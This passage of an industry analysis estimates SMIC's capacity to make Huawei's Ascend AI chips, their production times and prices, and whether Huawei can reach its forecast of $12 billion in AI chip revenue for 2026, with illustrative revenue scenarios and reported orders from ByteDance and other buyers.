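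Its forecast also leaves little room for Huawei's plan. The 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² it forecasts have the same total area as 1.4 to 1.5 million of the 950's dies. That would just about cover 750,000 950PRs before packaging losses, with nothing left for the 910C or the 950DT. Smaller dies yield better, so the number of good 950 dies could be higher. Even so, this forecast supports the view that SMIC's capacity is the limit more strongly than any other published forecast.

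Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 AI-chip wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend, and 18,000 by 2027. If 30 per cent of the dies had worked throughout 2025, 7,000 wafers a month would have given nearly 2 million good ones, about three times JP Morgan's figure for the same factories. But Morgan Stanley expected the yield to reach 30 per cent by the end of the year, and a much lower average before then would bring the two estimates closer together.

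Capacity estimates may also hide a shortage in one process, because they combine SMIC's lines at 7nm and below. The 950PR probably needs N+3, which uses a second round of line doubling, and Huawei's newest phone processor needs N+3 too. If SMIC had equipped only some of its advanced lines for N+3, the 950PR could run short of wafers while N+2 lines still had room. This is a guess, since no published estimate separates the two processes, but it could explain the scarcity of 950PRs in September without an HBM shortage or a very low yield.

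### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan's eight-month estimate for SMIC includes about six months to process the wafer and two for packaging and assembly, according to 3DTested. The usual comparison figure for TSMC, about three months, covers only wafer processing. TSMC needs 90 to 100 days to process a 7nm-class wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, so its full cycle is four to five months. SMIC's cycle is therefore three to four months longer than TSMC's, rather than the five months implied by the usual comparison.

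DUV doesn't fully explain the difference, because TSMC's first 7nm processes, N7 and N7P, also used only DUV and did not take nearly as long. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the better immersion machines, so wafers have to wait for them, or that its factories have slower tools and less automation. Packaging may also take longer if SMIC has to send wafers to another company.

A factory with a long production cycle can make as many chips a month as one with a short cycle. Suppose two lines each start 10,000 wafers a month, and one takes six months to process a wafer while the other takes three. Once both are running steadily, each finishes 10,000 wafers a month, though the slower line holds 60,000 unfinished wafers and the faster one 30,000. Time that a wafer spends in a scarce machine does limit output, but time spent waiting in a queue only delays chips. TMTPost's columnist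 is therefore only partly right to treat SMIC's longer production time as a cap on output.

The delay makes it harder for SMIC to improve its yield. When engineers change an early step, they may have to wait months for the finished wafer to find out whether the change worked. The delay also slows Huawei's response to demand. Tom's Hardware attributes the surge in orders largely to the release of DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026. If SMIC started extra wafers in May, the finished chips would arrive around January 2027. Until then, Huawei could raise its prices but could not increase its output much.

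For the same reason, a yearly average understates how many wafers Huawei needed at the right time. Reuters' sources expected full 950PR shipments to begin only in the second half of 2026. Chips finished between July and December would come from wafers SMIC started between about November 2025 and April 2026. To finish nearly all 750,000 chips between July and December, SMIC would have had to start twice as many wafers a month as the yearly average, or about 5,500 at 40 per cent yield and 10,900 at 20 per cent. The second figure is more than the low estimate of Ascend's entire allocation.

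Xu's remark in September that few 950PRs were on the market suggests that most of the production came even later. If Huawei had finished 150,000 by the end of that month, the other 600,000 would have to come from wafers started between February and April. At 40 per cent yield, with a fifth lost in packaging, that means about 8,700 wafers a month. This one chip would then need slightly more than the low estimate, even though the same plan spread over a year needs only 2,700 wafers a month.

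These dates depend on JP Morgan's estimate for the 910C. The 950PR could take longer because N+3 has more steps, or less time because the chip's packaging may be simpler. If the full cycle were six months instead of eight, SMIC would have started the wafers for the last 600,000 chips between April and June. It would still have needed to start about 8,700 wafers a month, but it would have had two more months to prepare. SMIC could also have moved Huawei's wafers up the queue. It did this for some urgent orders in the second quarter, but did not say whether any of them were for Ascend chips.

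## What the limit does to the $12 billion

Higher prices can make up for revenue Huawei loses to a chip shortage, and Ascend prices rose sharply in 2026. Whether Huawei reaches the $12 billion it expected in spring depends on which chips it sells as well as how many, because its most expensive card costs about four times as much as its cheapest.

### Revenue per chip in 2025

The usual shipment count for 2025 comes from a report by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters saw. It put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000 chips, out of 1.65 million from all Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC counted accelerator cards shipped in China, according to the Reuters text in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production is close,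 at 800,000.

Dividing the $7.5 billion that Huawei reportedly earned in 2025 by 812,000 cards gives about $9,200 each. At that average, earning $12 billion would take 1.3 million cards, 60 per cent more than in 2025.

The average covers chips with very different prices. Reuters' sources said a 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026, or $13,400 at the exchange rate Reuters used in September (about 6.71 yuan to the dollar). If Huawei had sold 653,000 910Cs in 2025, as Patel and colleagues forecast, they would have brought in $8.8 billion at that price, more than Huawei's reported AI chip revenue for the year.

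A smaller number of 910Cs fits the 2025 figures better. In Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, unnamed sources said that the 600,000 910Cs planned for 2026 would be roughly double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Those would have earned about $4 billion, leaving $3.5 billion for the other 512,000 cards, or $6,800 each. That is almost exactly half the price of a 910C, and the older 910B has half as many logic dies and half as much memory. The match suggests that average revenue per card was low in 2025 because many of the cards were 910Bs. It doesn't prove that Bloomberg's sources were right, because large customers may have paid less than the list price and Huawei may have kept some chips for itself. If the 910Bs do explain the low average, Huawei could reach $12 billion with fewer than 1.3 million cards in 2026.

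### What 750,000 950PRs would bring in

The sources who described Huawei's plan for 750,000 950PRs expected the standard card to cost about 50,000 yuan and a premium version with HBM about 70,000, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. If Huawei delivered all 750,000 cards, it would take in $5.6 billion at the lower price and $7.8 billion at the higher one. At the weaker yuan of 2025, about 7.1 to the dollar, the range would be $5.3 billion to $7.4 billion.

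In April The Information reported that the price of the 950PR had risen 20 per cent in a few weeks. Five people with direct knowledge of the purchases said that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others had ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips to offer DeepSeek's upcoming V4 model through their cloud services and use it in their own applications. With 20 per cent added to both prices, the full plan would be worth between $6.7 billion and $9.4 billion.

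The lower end is more likely, since the premium card needs scarce HBM and Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably has none. Adding 20 per cent to 50,000 yuan gives 60,000, which Reuters' sources later gave as the price at the start of the year. That price also fits the Financial Times report, whose sources said that most of Huawei's orders for 2026 were for the 950PR. If they meant most of the value, the 950PR's share is above $6 billion. At 60,000 yuan, 750,000 cards would earn $6.7 billion, or 56 per cent of the forecast. At 50,000 yuan, they would earn slightly less than half.

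### The 910C and the 950DT

If the 950PR brought in $6.7 billion, Huawei would need another $5.3 billion from its other chips to reach $12 billion. The 910C alone could bring in that much. At 90,000 yuan each, Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 910Cs for 2026 comes to $5.8 billion, and Bloomberg's older figure of 600,000 comes to $8 billion. So if Huawei met its 950PR plan and made as many 910Cs as Epoch AI expects, it could pass $12 billion without selling any 950DTs.

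The 950DT could fill the same gap with far fewer chips. At the September price of $37,255, Huawei would need about 140,000 of them to earn $5.3 billion. If all the 950PRs were premium cards at the higher April price, the gap would shrink to $2.6 billion and 70,000 would be enough. But the 950DT's price is still uncertain. Epoch AI assumed $20,000, and at that price Huawei would need between 130,000 and 265,000.

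Huawei is unlikely to deliver even 70,000 in time, since Eric Xu expected large-scale supply only at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to 凤凰网's transcript. A full-size 950DT SuperPoD holds 8,192 cards, which would cost about $305 million at the September price. Filling the gap would therefore take enough cards for roughly nine to seventeen SuperPoDs, and Huawei would have to deliver nearly all of them in the last weeks of the year.

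There may be one very large buyer. The introduction to the same transcript mentions a cluster of 256,000 cards that was being deployed and tested in September. If these are 950DTs at the September price, the cards alone are worth $9.5 billion. The transcript doesn't name the customer or say how many cards were already in place, and Xu's remarks suggest that most were still to come. Whether a few large deliveries fall before or after 31 December could change the year's revenue by more than a billion dollars.

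### What the count of 384-chip systems adds

Huawei's public count of SuperPoDs gives some idea of 910C sales. Xu said Huawei had shipped 1,000 systems, which contain 384,000 910Cs. At 90,000 yuan each, those chips would be worth about $5.1 billion, close to the amount Huawei needs on top of the 950PR. But the count is cumulative and includes the 300 or so systems already in place by September 2025. The chips added in the following year would be worth $3.6 billion, and some of that belongs to 2025.

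Deliveries seem to have sped up over the summer. 王's *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布* (2026), in the newspaper 每日经济新闻, links to a story from 17 July. According to that story's headline, more than 750 of the 384-chip systems were in commercial use. If the true numbers were close to these minimums, Huawei added about 450 systems in the ten months to July and 250 in the next two months. The 250 systems would contain 96,000 chips, worth $1.3 billion. These deliveries may also have used up much of Huawei's stock, since Liang reported in August that the 910C had sold out.

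*华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reported that the 1,000 systems in the September announcement were Ascend 950 SuperPoDs. That can't be right if they were similar to the 1,024-card machine Huawei exhibited in July. A thousand of those would contain more than a million cards, and Xu was saying at the time that the 950DT systems were still in testing. Xu and TechNode both attributed the count to the 910C. The mistake probably came from a speech by Wang Tao, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen. According to 芯智讯's *昇腾960芯片将提前至明年一季度发布 性能翻倍提升* (2026), Wang gave the total for all Ascend SuperPoDs, then said that the 950 version was entering large-scale commercial use.

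Wang's second statement is hard to reconcile with Xu's from the same day. Wang may have meant that Huawei had begun to sell the systems, or been referring to smaller ones. Xu's account is the safer guide to revenue because he was talking about supply.

### Deliveries in the first half of 2026

IDC also has the best recent delivery count, which the newspaper 南方都市报 reported in October. By that count, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 per cent.

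At the 2025 average of $9,200, Huawei's 572,000 chips would be worth $5.3 billion, or 44 per cent of the full-year forecast. If they were all 910Cs at 90,000 yuan, they would be worth $7.7 billion. To meet the forecast, Huawei would need another $4.3 billion to $6.7 billion in the second half. Even the larger amount looks within reach, because Huawei could earn it by shipping another 572,000 chips at an average of about 79,000 yuan, slightly less than the price of a 950PR in September.

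The first-half figure is surprisingly high, though. Full 950PR shipments were due to begin only in the second half, so most of the 572,000 should have been older chips. But Epoch AI expected Huawei to make only 430,000 910Cs in the whole year. Huawei may have had more TSMC dies and foreign memory left than Epoch AI assumed, or it may still have been selling 910Bs. IDC may also have counted cards that had left Huawei but weren't yet in use.

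If IDC is right, the supply of older chips held up well in early 2026, which makes the $12 billion easier to reach. IDC's finding is weaker evidence about the second half, because the stocks of TSMC dies and Samsung memory were running down.

No revised forecast seems to have appeared by early December. In September the site Kurs still put expected revenue at $12 billion (*Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*). The Financial Times' sources thought the figure could rise if production beat Huawei's projections, so the $12 billion already allowed for the output that Huawei expected in spring. A shortage would push revenue below $12 billion only if supply fell short of what Huawei had planned for.

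### How far higher prices can make up for missing chips

The table shows how revenue would change if some of the chips failed to arrive. Its totals are illustrative, calculated from reported prices rather than published by Huawei or any analyst. The prices used are 60,000 yuan for a 950PR, 90,000 for a 910C and 250,000 for a 950DT, converted at 6.71 yuan to the dollar. The figure of 430,000 910Cs is Epoch AI's estimate. The figure of 50,000 950DTs is an assumption, set at less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate to allow for the late start Xu described.

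| Scenario | 950PR | 910C | 950DT | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan met | 750,000 | 430,000 | 50,000 | $14.3 billion |
| 950PR output a third short | 500,000 | 430,000 | 50,000 | $12.1 billion |
| 950DT late | 750,000 | 430,000 | None | $12.5 billion |
| 950PR a third short and 950DT late | 500,000 | 430,000 | None | $10.2 billion |
| The same, with September prices on half the cards | 500,000 | 430,000 | None | $11.6 billion |
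| The same, with September prices on all the cards | 500,000 | 430,000 | None | $13.0 billion |

The first total is well above $12 billion. Huawei may have expected fewer 910Cs than Epoch AI did, or given its largest customers a discount, and its forecast covered only orders received by spring. With this margin, Huawei could lose a third of its 950PRs or all its 950DTs and still reach about $12 billion. If it lost both, it would need higher prices to reach that figure.

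The result depends a good deal on how many 910Cs Huawei makes. Every 100,000 fewer 910Cs would cost Huawei $1.3 billion, compared with $0.9 billion for the same number of 950PRs. If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs, each total in the table would fall by between $1.7 billion and $2.1 billion. Making a third fewer 950PRs would then be enough for Huawei to miss the forecast at the earlier prices.

How much a price rise helps depends on how many of the delivered cards it applies to. If Huawei delivers a fraction q of the cards it planned, and a share s of those cards sells at a price higher by a fraction r, its revenue from them is

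q × (1 + s × r)

times the planned amount. The 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan to about 80,000, so r is one third. If every card sold at the new price, Huawei could deliver 25 per cent fewer and earn the same. If half did, it could deliver only 14 per cent fewer, and if a quarter did, only 8 per cent fewer.

The share is probably small for 2026, because the orders behind the forecast were to take up most of Huawei's expected output. Unless the contracts let Huawei change the price, cards delivered in the autumn may still sell at the spring price, and customers who agreed to pay more in September may not get their cards until 2027.

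It is also unclear who collects the higher price. Reuters' sources said that Huawei itself had raised the price it quoted for the 950DT. For the 950PR and the 910C, they gave only selling prices. In a shortage, dealers who bought cards earlier can charge more for them, and the increase doesn't go to Huawei.

Higher memory prices complicate the comparison further. When Huawei passes the cost of HBM on to its customers, its revenue rises but its profit may not. When it has agreed to a fixed price, its profit falls, and it may prefer to use the scarce memory for newer orders at higher prices. Huawei reportedly asked some customers to supply their own HBM, which could reduce its revenue because it would presumably charge less for a card without the memory.

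If an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, wafers that SMIC started after April add nothing to Huawei's 2026 revenue, however much customers offer for the chips. Large systems add a further delay, since the buyer may accept and pay for a SuperPoD only after Huawei has installed and tested it. A late 950DT reduces 2026 revenue by about four times as much as a late 950PR, but Huawei can still book the money in 2027.

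### Orders from ByteDance and others

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest reported order. In 2025 TechNode relayed a report from a Chinese chip-industry site that the company planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. This would be nearly half of Huawei's forecast. The July column in TMTPost put ByteDance's Ascend budget at 20 billion yuan, out of 45 billion for all Chinese AI chips, and didn't name a source for either number.

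At 60,000 yuan per card, 40 billion yuan would pay for about 670,000 950PRs, almost 90 per cent of the number Huawei planned to ship to all its customers. The smaller budget would pay for about 330,000, which fits better with The Information's report that several companies together had ordered hundreds of thousands. ByteDance could also have planned to spend 40 billion yuan and cut the amount when it found that Huawei couldn't deliver, or it could have meant to spend part of the money on 910Cs.

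There are signs that ByteDance did have to look elsewhere. TMTPost's columnist quoted an industry insider who said Huawei could not deliver, and gave this as the reason ByteDance had turned to Iluvatar CoreX. In September, one of Reuters' sources said Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units for the year and was diverting chips it had meant to use itself. Huawei was still ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier.

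Losing part of ByteDance's business needn't lower Huawei's revenue in 2026, because other customers would take the same chips. The orders matter more as evidence of how much Huawei could sell. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese suppliers would sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026, according to the Financial Times. Huawei's $12 billion would be 57 per cent of that. In 2025 it shipped 49 per cent of the Chinese-made cards that IDC counted, so the forecast implies a plausible share of the market.

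### What counts as AI chip revenue

The Financial Times didn't define "AI chip revenue", and Huawei didn't respond to its request for comment. If the $12 billion includes the networking equipment, cooling and software in a complete SuperPoD, Huawei can reach it with fewer chips. If those made up a fifth of the revenue, for example, the cards would need to bring in only $9.6 billion, less than the lowest total in the table.

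Based on the 2025 figures, Huawei seems to count the revenue more narrowly. Complete systems should bring in more per chip than the price of a card, but average revenue per chip was $9,200, well below the $13,400 price of a 910C a few months later. The large number of 910Bs explains much of the difference, but the average still leaves little room for revenue from servers and networks. Wang Tao said in September that Huawei's AI strategy was to make its money from hardware, according to 董. Most of the $12 billion therefore probably comes from equipment sales, but it is unclear how Huawei divides the price of a system between the chips and the rest.

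Huawei's revenue forecast may not include the chips it keeps for its own use. Its cloud division began renting out clusters of Ascend 950s in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Sales between divisions don't count as revenue in a company's consolidated accounts, so Huawei would instead record the rent from cloud customers over the years they use the chips. The forecast might still include internal sales if it came from the chip division's own books.

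If Huawei shipped 1.3 million chips in 2026 and put a tenth of them in its own data centres, it would give up about $1.2 billion in immediate sales at the 2025 average price. IDC's shipment counts may include such chips. If they do, multiplying the counts by a price overstates what Huawei has earned from outside customers.

Huawei decides how many chips to keep. Xu said in September that Huawei supplied only a few customers abroad, yet its cloud division opened the Ascend 950 service to foreign customers ten weeks later. That service may use few chips, but while supply is short, Huawei could have immediately sold each card in its own cloud for 80,000 yuan or more.
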